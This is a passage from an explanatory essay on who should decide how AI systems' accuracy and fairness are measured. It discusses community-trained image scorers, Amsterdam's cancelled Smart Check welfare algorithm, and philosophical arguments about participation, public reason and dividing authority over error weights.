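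The lead for the first Kenyan organisation rated some pictures again six months later. The two sets of ratings had an agreement of 0.54 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, compared with only 0.24 between the scorer and the lead. The lead often gave a lower rating the second time after noticing a mistake in the picture, which resembles the criteria drift among the developers who tested EvalGen.

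Used as filters, the scorers let through 69–90% of the pictures the leads considered good and 20–50% of those they considered bad. The untrained model let through nearly everything. A magazine could use a scorer to narrow down a large set of pictures, but somebody from the community should still look at the ones it plans to print.

The scorers also need a fair amount of data. Their performance levelled off at around 300 ratings, and the scorer for one community that supplied fewer was unreliable. Small organisations might struggle to provide 300, even though standard metrics may serve them worst.

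### Whether one person can speak for a community

The most obvious weakness of this method is that it relies on a single rater. The researchers argue that the leads had earned the authority to speak for their communities. Before rating anything, the lead for people with impaired vision spent three months consulting community members, including through a workshop with 16 people and visits to schools and colleges across Kenya, where more than 50 people helped to produce and review photographs.

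That is a good argument for letting the lead choose the photographs, since members could discuss those. It is weaker for the 300 ratings, which the lead gave alone. The lead also rated the test pictures, so the agreement figures measure only how well the scorer predicts the lead's ratings. The researchers could find out how well it predicts other members' ratings by asking ten of them to rate the test pictures. If those members disagreed sharply with the lead, the organisation could decide whether to train the scorer on several people's ratings.

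The researchers better handled another common criticism, that researchers tend to fix the dimensions of a judgment in advance. They asked for one overall rating because the leads found it hard to separate representation from picture quality, and because a list of dimensions would have taken decisions away from the community. But the researchers did take one decision away by removing pictures they considered truly offensive, such as ones with deformed bodies, before the leads saw them. This spared the leads some distress, but it also means nobody has tested the scorers on the worst pictures.

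### A council that wanted the project stopped

In Amsterdam, a group of participants wanted the city to abandon Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, rather than find a better metric for it. Caseworkers send suspicious applications to investigators, who find no wrongdoing more than half the time. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that officials hoped to flag fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

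In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". The city's own account, on Openresearch Amsterdam, lists three objections:

- Treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud was discriminatory.
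- The algorithm used too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The council also pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so even a good system would raise many false alarms, as with melanoma. If it caught all 30 frauds in 1,000 applications and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest, it would flag about 49 honest people. The council was judging Smart Check as a fraud detector, but the city could reply that it looked for major errors in general, which are more common than fraud.

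The city removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, but it carried on with the project. The council then stopped taking part. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) notes that abstaining can be a form of participation. Here, it at least prevented the city from claiming the council's support.

Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, thought the council would never have approved the project because there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may have been right about the outcome, but the members had good reason to be wary, since an earlier Dutch algorithm had contributed to false accusations of benefit fraud against nearly 35,000 parents. If the city would have gone ahead whatever the council said, it was consulting the members only on how to build Smart Check.

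Delgado and colleagues heard similar accounts from people in the public sector, where a law sometimes required a risk assessment tool before anyone had consulted the people affected. Mushkani cites Sloane and colleagues and Birhane and colleagues to warn that participation becomes a token gesture when it comes after the main decisions. Amsterdam worked on Smart Check for about two years before it consulted the council.

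### What Amsterdam measured

Officials, not the council, chose the definition of fairness. They wanted people from different groups to be wrongly flagged at similar rates, which is close to the metric ProPublica used for defendants. In May 2022, the first version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tested its caseworkers in the same way and found that they made more mistakes about Dutch nationals and women.

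The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. The final version used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. In a pilot that began in April 2023, it labelled real applications as worth investigating or not. An employee checked each label, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register.

Accounts of the Smart Check pilot differ, but both agree that the city couldn't show the system was fair. Openresearch Amsterdam reports that it seemed to work better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, but that the test for bias was inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center article concludes that the system was still neither fair nor effective.

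In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher advising the city, recommended ending the project. He thought that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown it was needed. Later that month the alderman in charge stopped it because he couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council backed him on 17 April 2024.

No algorithm could meet a standard of certainty, and the caseworkers hadn't met it either. Cancelling Smart Check left in place a process that also made more mistakes about some groups than others. But the Participation Council was concerned about more than error rates. An advocate for welfare recipients feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls", which would make mistakes harder to correct. A caseworker's mistake affects one applicant at a time, and the applicant can at least ask the caseworker to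 explain it.

The Participation Council got the result it wanted about 20 months after asking for it. Openresearch Amsterdam says that citizen participation played a crucial role in the project's development and that the city council shared the Participation Council's concerns. But elected politicians made the decision, and they did so after an expert's advice and an inconclusive test. The Participation Council could advise the city to stop but could not force it to, and it has not existed since 2024.

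### What participation changed

Participation can change the metric, the system or only people's willingness to accept it. The projects differ in which of these they tested.

| Project | Metric | System | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-matching survey | Weights for seven given metrics | No real system | Not measured |
| Food donations | New rule for ranking recipients | Fairer results on past donations | Participants trusted the algorithm |
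| Credit criteria | 32 criteria beyond a single existing metric | Model built only for the study | Not measured |
| Community Scorers | New metric for each community | Simulated filter | Not measured |
| Smart Check | City kept its own | Fewer variables, then cancelled | Participation Council stayed opposed |

Researchers have shown fairly convincingly that participants can produce metrics that experts wouldn't have chosen. There is much less evidence that these metrics improve a system in daily use, mainly because the researchers had no such system to change. Amsterdam did have one, and participants there changed its inputs but not its measure of fairness.

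In Amsterdam, the city's consultation produced a written demand to stop, which doesn't fit well with the suspicion critics sometimes have that organisations invite participation only to make people more accepting of a decision. Still, the food donation project is the only one in the table with evidence of greater trust, and its participants had real influence over the rule. *The Right to AI* (2025) similarly suggests that people are more inclined to trust AI tools when they understand how and why a project uses certain data, but that repeated consultation with no visible result may wear them out.

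### Pay, time and scale

Taking part is work, and Sloane and colleagues have criticised machine-learning projects for relying on people's labour without acknowledging it. The projects described here paid most of their participants. Yokota and Nakao based their payment of $2.42 on the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The people who wrote credit criteria received a $20 voucher, or about $12.60 an hour. The disability organisations signed contracts that included financial support, and they control who may use their photographs.

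Paying participants makes the process fairer but also expensive to repeat. Each disability organisation spent three to four months on the research, whereas training a scorer took less than three and a half hours on a single graphics processor. Covering 100 communities in the same way would require 40,000 photographs and 30,000 ratings. More computing power would hardly reduce the cost, because people do nearly all of the work.

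Developers can instead use a model to extend a few people's judgments to many cases. In another project that Mushkani examines, 12 people rated 60 locations on 20 streets for inclusivity, and a model trained on their ratings then scored about 45,000 street images. The model may predict those 12 people's ratings well and still be wrong about streets unlike the ones they saw, so a city would need residents to check a sample of the scores before using them for planning.

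Nobody can take part in every decision. One person interviewed by Delgado and colleagues called full participation "an absurd argument", since a participant who came to the office every day would have no life left. Many projects therefore use stand-ins, such as teachers who imagine how children would react to educational software. Stand-ins are easier to involve than the people affected but may miss what only those people know. In the software example, some children could have tried it themselves.

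*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explores a way for more people to contribute at once, in which different groups supply separate models that work together as one system. The paper suggests that the groups could also govern the system jointly, with each model ranking the options and the Borda count combining the rankings, as in the food donation project. Joint governance is only a proposal so far, because the researchers assembled and ran the test systems themselves.

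## The competing claims to decide

Nobody can take part in every decision, so someone needs final authority over each part of a performance objective. Developers, domain experts, buyers, affected people and elected authorities can all claim that authority. They appeal to different principles, and a principle that works well for one part of the objective may be little help with another.

### What developers and experts know

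A developer knows what a model can do and what each improvement would cost. It may also have to pay compensation when the system fails, and it seems fair to let those who answer for a failure decide how to prevent it. But liability gives a company a reason to prevent only the errors it pays for. If the maker of a skin app has to compensate patients for missed melanomas, while patients and the health service pay for needless appointments, the company's cheapest policy is to flag nearly every mole.

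Companies can also choose which results to publish. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare this with greenwashing, in which a firm with a poor environmental record advertises the measures it does well on.

One reply is to make developers answer to more people. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) defines accountability as a duty to justify one's conduct to somebody, and one may face a sanction if that person finds the justification inadequate. A bank that turns down a loan might have to explain its data, error rates and threshold, and an applicant who rejected the explanation might get a person to reconsider the case. This would improve the bank's incentives, but it would also take the final decision away from the bank.

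Domain experts know what happens after an error. A dermatologist knows how much a delay reduces a patient's chance of survival, and a caseworker knows what an investigation does to a family. Z-Inspection, a method for assessing AI systems, relies on experts from many fields to work out what general ethical values require of a particular system. One such group assessed software that recognises cardiac arrests in emergency calls. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp object that it remains unclear how the experts should choose a metric or how they could justify their choice.

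Expertise can come close to settling the matter when both kinds of error cause the same harm. If a missed cardiac arrest and a false alarm that diverts an ambulance can both lead to deaths, doctors can estimate which threshold saves the most people, and few would object to using it. A welfare system's errors harm different people in different ways. An undetected overpayment costs taxpayers money, while a needless investigation causes an honest family distress, and casework experience can't determine how to weigh one against the other. An essay from Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, likewise argues that good collective decisions about AI need value judgments from wider society as well as technical expertise.

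### When buyers and users can choose

Buyers don't need to agree with anyone on how to measure accuracy. A writer whose spell-checker raises too many false alarms can switch to another, which gives the first company a reason to improve. This works well when the same person buys the product, uses it and suffers from its mistakes.

Customers have much less influence over a company they can't easily leave. *Digital Technology's Democratic Deficits* (2020), on the Blog of the APA, points out that Amazon's customers can rate products, complain and boycott the company, but can't vote on its decisions. Many affected people, such as the defendants in Broward County, are not customers.

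Even well-informed users can choose a metric that harms both themselves and others. Navigation apps such as Google Maps were designed to minimise each driver's journey time, which is what a driver would ask for. According to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, the apps sent so many cars down local roads that the average journey became longer and traffic in residential streets rose sharply. The residents had not chosen the apps, and no single driver could fix the problem by switching to another.

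### The all-affected principle

Perhaps the residents should have had a say because the traffic affected them. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, discuss the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The idea goes back at least to Justinian's law code, which held that "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl gave a well-known modern version, limited to government decisions. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately raised doubts. He asked whether people who pay more tax should have more say in tax decisions, since those decisions affect them more, and whether Latin Americans should vote in US elections.

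Even listing the affected people is hard, because who is affected can depend on which option is chosen. In the clinic with eight possible settings, moving from setting 5 to setting 6 would send 120 more healthy people to a specialist. Those people have a complaint only if the clinic picks setting 6, and nobody knows in advance who they are. The political theorist Robert Goodin avoids this problem by counting everyone a decision might affect. He concludes that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every such decision. For a clinic, a sensible version would cover everyone who might become its patient.

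Some narrower versions count only effects on especially important interests, or only people in a continuing relationship, such as members of the same firm. The rival all-subjected principle gives a say to those who are under an authority's power. That clearly includes a defendant in court, though it may not include a job applicant, because an employer can reject applicants but can't give them orders. Stehr (2022), in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*, argues that the all-subjected principle doesn't suit corporations, and defends the all-affected principle for them despite its very wide range.

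Affected people also disagree with one another. Defendants who won't commit another crime have reason to want fewer false positives, and people a released defendant might harm have reason to want fewer false negatives.

A natural way to divide influence among the people affected is in proportion to how strongly the decision affects each of them. Fung and Gray note that some institutions already come close to this. A school's parent-teacher association, for example, is usually open to its parents and teachers but not to the whole neighbourhood. But the proposal is circular when the decision is how much weight to give each kind of error, because someone would have to compare an unjustified jail term with a burglary to work out the shares. That comparison is what the affected people were supposed to decide.

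The principle is easier to defend if it doesn't have to allocate votes. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of it as a tripwire that calls for an investigation when a decision harms people's important interests and they have no way to influence it. Influence can take forms other than a vote, such as a right to speak, a trade union, or a legal duty on the decision maker to review the effects on others. On this reading, the borrowers whom CarCorp sorted by credit score had a legitimate complaint, even though nobody could say how many votes they deserved.

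### A say for its own sake

Most arguments for involving affected people promise a better system, so they give no reason to involve anyone else if experts could produce an equally good one alone. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) offers a reason that doesn't depend on results. It draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated if others can determine the conditions of their actions "without reciprocation". A welfare applicant with no influence over the software that selects people for investigation is in this position, even if the software never makes a mistake about them.

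Wielinga and Buijsman also cite evidence that people care about having a voice. In a 2019 experiment led by Min Kyung Lee, groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Participants considered the algorithm fairer after they could discuss and change the result, but not after an explanation of how it worked. Yet 80% of the groups left the result as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may have valued the chance to be heard, or may simply have found that they couldn't improve on the algorithm's division. Either way, the experiment measured whether people thought the process was fair, and a skilful organiser could create that impression with a consultation that changed nothing.

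Participation can be unfair if it makes disadvantaged people work for the benefit of others. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus compares this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects to make buildings more accessible. Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants and giving them control over how an organisation governs a system, rather than asking them to help design it. This is good advice for accuracy metrics, because benefit claimants could approve or reject a proposed set of error weights in an afternoon, whereas labelling thousands of cases would take them weeks.

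*The Right to AI* makes a stronger claim for affected people, arguing that they should own and manage data collectively and that participation balances efficiency and democratic legitimacy better than market or state control.

### Elected authorities and public justification

An elected authority is the only claimant that can settle a dispute for everyone, including the people who lose, and that voters can remove if they dislike the result.

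In practice, politicians often leave the choice to others. *From technology to democracy* (2026) examines the standards, voluntary codes and supervised trials that support the EU AI Act. It concludes that none is inherently democratic and that they need safeguards such as public participation. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities, where civil servants often develop algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians.

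A majority may impose its values on everyone else. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Masley criticises "homogenizing democracy", which tries to discover the majority's values and organise all of society around them. In a welfare system, a majority that never claims benefits might accept a very high rate of false alarms against those who do.

Binns's account of accountability suggests a limit on what a majority may do. It starts by asking whose standards should prevail when a bank explains why it refused a loan and the applicant rejects the explanation. Always applying the bank's standards would make the explanation a formality, but if the applicant's always prevailed, one person with unusual views could block even the most accurate and responsible system.

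Binns's solution is public reason, an idea with roots in Rousseau and Kant that John Rawls developed further. It requires that rules binding everyone rest on principles all reasonable people can accept. A law that depends on Catholic doctrine fails this test because atheists can reasonably reject the doctrine, even if it is true.

Public reason would rule out software that scores tenants by copying landlords' past prejudice against a religion. It would also give tenants who used to benefit from that prejudice no grounds to object to losing their advantage. Binns suggests that governments may have to meet a stricter standard than companies, though companies often have to justify themselves publicly too.

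Binns argues that this is still useful even though democratic lawmakers should already follow public reason when they regulate AI. His reasons are that lawmakers can't foresee how every system will develop, and that making an organisation state its goals and limits can bring violations to light.

Public reason is better at excluding bad metrics than at choosing between good ones. Those who want COMPAS to have equal precision for Black and White defendants and those who want equal error rates can both appeal to equal treatment, a principle that reasonable people accept. An elected body would still have to choose, but it would owe the losing side a justification that doesn't depend on the majority's religion or interests.

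### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) makes five objections to calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. Others have offered replies, which vary in strength.

1. The demand for democracy rests on weak grounds. As Wielinga and Buijsman present his argument, AI is always part of an institution that already has the relevant power, so it doesn't need separate democratic approval. They reply that social media feeds and search engines have their influence only because of their algorithms. The reply works less well for COMPAS, because courts could jail people long before they had software.
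2. Democratising AI duplicates existing institutions. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave many important choices open. If a law requires watermarks on AI-generated text, that doesn't mean voters have agreed that companies may replace translators with AI. The EU AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy leaves a similar gap.
3. Participation uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustice. The most marginalised people often "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part. Payment helps with the money, but Wielinga and Buijsman accept that some people can't take part at all, such as those too ill to work, and that officials must find other ways to represent them.
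4. Participation is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own. For example, a panel of people whom a welfare office had wrongly investigated might reduce false alarms but overlook people whom the office underpays. A more varied panel would help, but no panel can represent every interest.
5. Democracy is the wrong remedy for unjust algorithms. Repairing a discriminatory hiring system may require better data or stricter enforcement, and a vote guarantees neither. Wielinga and Buijsman think that a process in which oppressed groups had real influence would probably help. They concede that there may be better ways to fix such problems, and fall back on the argument that people deserve a say for its own sake.

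Himmelreich proposes instead to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. This suits public bodies. Amsterdam's elected politicians stopped Smart Check without any new institution, and a law could require a court that buys risk scores to publish its choice of error rates. The proposal offers less to people whom a private lender or employer rejects, because there may be no public body in charge of the decision.

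In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common arguments against democratising AI are misconceptions, though they accept it may have drawbacks. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means. This matters here because the two sides may want similar things in practice. A rule that a city council must approve a welfare system's error weights after hearing from claimants would make the administration more democratic, as Himmelreich wants, and give affected people a voice, as Wielinga and Buijsman want.

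### Specialists offer, stakeholders choose

Somebody has to show a council the options before it can approve any weights. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) gives this task to data scientists and the choice to stakeholders. It adds that stakeholders must keep revisiting their choice, because a system changes the world it measures. When a prosecutor's office uses scores to prioritise cases, the scores affect which witnesses it interviews and which evidence it analyses, so later data partly reflects the earlier scores.

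Data scientists also have a duty under the proposal to look for better options. The proposal cites research on several public policy projects in which making a model fairer reduced its accuracy very little. It argues that trade-offs between fairness and accuracy look unavoidable mainly when teams compare individual algorithms, instead of also varying the data, features and the rest of the system. A council should therefore ask how hard the team looked for alternatives before accepting that the team must sacrifice one goal for another.

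But whoever draws up the list of options can steer the result, even when someone else chooses freely from it. Suppose the developer shows a doctor only settings 1 to 4 from the clinic example. A doctor who considers a missed melanoma as bad as 44 false alarms would pick setting 4, which misses 12 melanomas. With all eight settings on the list, the same doctor would pick setting 6, which misses four. Publishing the full range of results, and letting stakeholders request others, would make this steering harder.

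Stakeholders also can't choose an option the organisers left off the list, such as having no system at all, which Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted.

### Several metrics side by side

Pluralists question whether everyone needs the same metric. They would let each group keep its own and publish the results together, so that a minority's metric isn't lost in an average and nobody has to put a monetary value on distress.

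A hypothetical city receives 1,000 welfare applications, 100 of which contain serious errors. It can keep relying on its caseworkers or buy one of two systems.

| | Caseworkers | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors found | 40 | 70 | 45 |
| Correct applications flagged | 60 | 130 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 35% | 50% |

The finance department cares about the first row and prefers X. Claimants care about the second row and investigators about the third, and both groups prefer Y. Publishing all three metrics makes the disagreement clear, but the city still has to decide whom to investigate. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp make the same point about reports that list every available fairness metric.

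The city could give each group a veto over its own metric. Suppose the finance department insists on finding at least 60 errors, while claimants accept at most 45 false alarms. Neither system passes, so the caseworkers carry on as before. Yet Y is better than the caseworkers on all three metrics, so the vetoes leave every group worse off than it would be with Y. The outcome depends heavily on what happens when the groups can't agree, and a group that likes the present arrangement can keep it by vetoing every alternative.

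Pluralism works much better when each person can have a different version of a system. A filter that hides toxic comments could learn from the labels of the annotators each user trusts. Two users' filters might disagree about a joke, and each could be accurate by its own user's standards. Binns mentions dating services, where hardly anyone objects to algorithms that take account of gender and sexuality, although the same behaviour would be unacceptable in a housing service.

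Adapting a product to its users still doesn't protect anyone else. Navigation apps gave each driver a personal route but sent traffic past other people's homes. Even a comment filter that changes only one user's screen affects the people whose comments it hides. And many users never change the settings, so whoever picks the default chooses for them.

### Dividing the decisions

Even when everyone must share one system, different bodies can make different parts of the decision. The table shows who seems to have the strongest claim to each part.

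| Decision | Strongest claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The body responsible for the service, after hearing from affected people | It has to say what the service is for |
| Error weights | The people who bear the errors, or an elected authority if they conflict | Experts can estimate harms but not decide whose matter more |
| Test data | Independent evaluators with advice from domain experts | They have the skills and don't gain from a high score |
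| Pass mark | A public authority if people can't opt out, otherwise the buyer | Somebody must be able to refuse the system |

Competence matters most in choosing the test data. Deciding how many cases each group needs is largely a statistical problem once someone has named the groups, though affected people may notice a group that the evaluators forgot. Competence matters least in deciding how to weight the two kinds of error when they harm different people. Developers don't have the strongest claim to any of the four decisions, but they would still design the model and advise on what is possible.

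When different groups set different parts of a metric, their choices can conflict. Suppose patients decide that missing one melanoma is as bad as 44 false alarms. The clinic should then use setting 6, which finds 96% of melanomas. A regulator that requires a recall of 99% would overrule the patients, perhaps unknowingly, because only setting 8 passes, and that setting makes sense only for people who consider a missed melanoma worse than 160 false alarms.

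The regulator could avoid this by using the patients' weight in the pass mark. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that a model need only be better than what the organisation does now. It cites a project to reduce the number of people in jail, where the developers compared their model with the court service's existing rule for setting priorities. If the clinic's doctors miss ten melanomas and raise 300 false alarms, their errors are as bad as 740 false alarms at the patients' weight. Setting 6 passes because its errors are only as bad as 566. The comparison also forces the clinic to measure how well its doctors do, and the results may be embarrassing. If the doctors do very badly, a model could beat them and still be poor, so the regulator may also need an absolute minimum.

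Affected people also need a way to challenge the result. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* names three conditions: people must be able to organise, they must have access to independent information, and power must be divided. A lone claimant can't check whether a system flags one group more often, but a claimants' association could hire somebody to check if the city published the system's results. The association would also need somewhere to take its complaint, and going to the team that built the system is unlikely to be enough.

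### Stakes, reversibility and opting out

A music service can decide for itself how much weight to give each kind of error, because a bad recommendation wastes only a few seconds of the listener's time, too little to justify a public consultation. The case for outside control is stronger when the stakes are higher, and when people can't undo an error or avoid the system.

If a caseworker checks every flag before a family loses any money, many mistakes can be reversed, and a good appeals process can make up for limited consultation beforehand. If the system stops payments at once, the family may lose its home before it wins an appeal. In that case, claimants need a say before launch, and the city should test the system without letting it affect payments.

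Users of a skin app for the general public can see a doctor instead, so they have a good claim to set their own threshold. A cautious user could accept more false alarms to reduce the chance of a missed melanoma. But the harm from a missed melanoma may be irreversible, and few users can judge whether the app's probabilities are right. A regulator should therefore set a minimum standard for the app and leave the rest to the user.

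The right to opt out can also disappear without any change in the law. A job applicant who dislikes one employer's CV filter can apply elsewhere. But if most employers license the same filter, its error weights determine who gets an interview across an industry. An elected authority then has nearly as strong a claim to limit those weights as it has in a welfare system.
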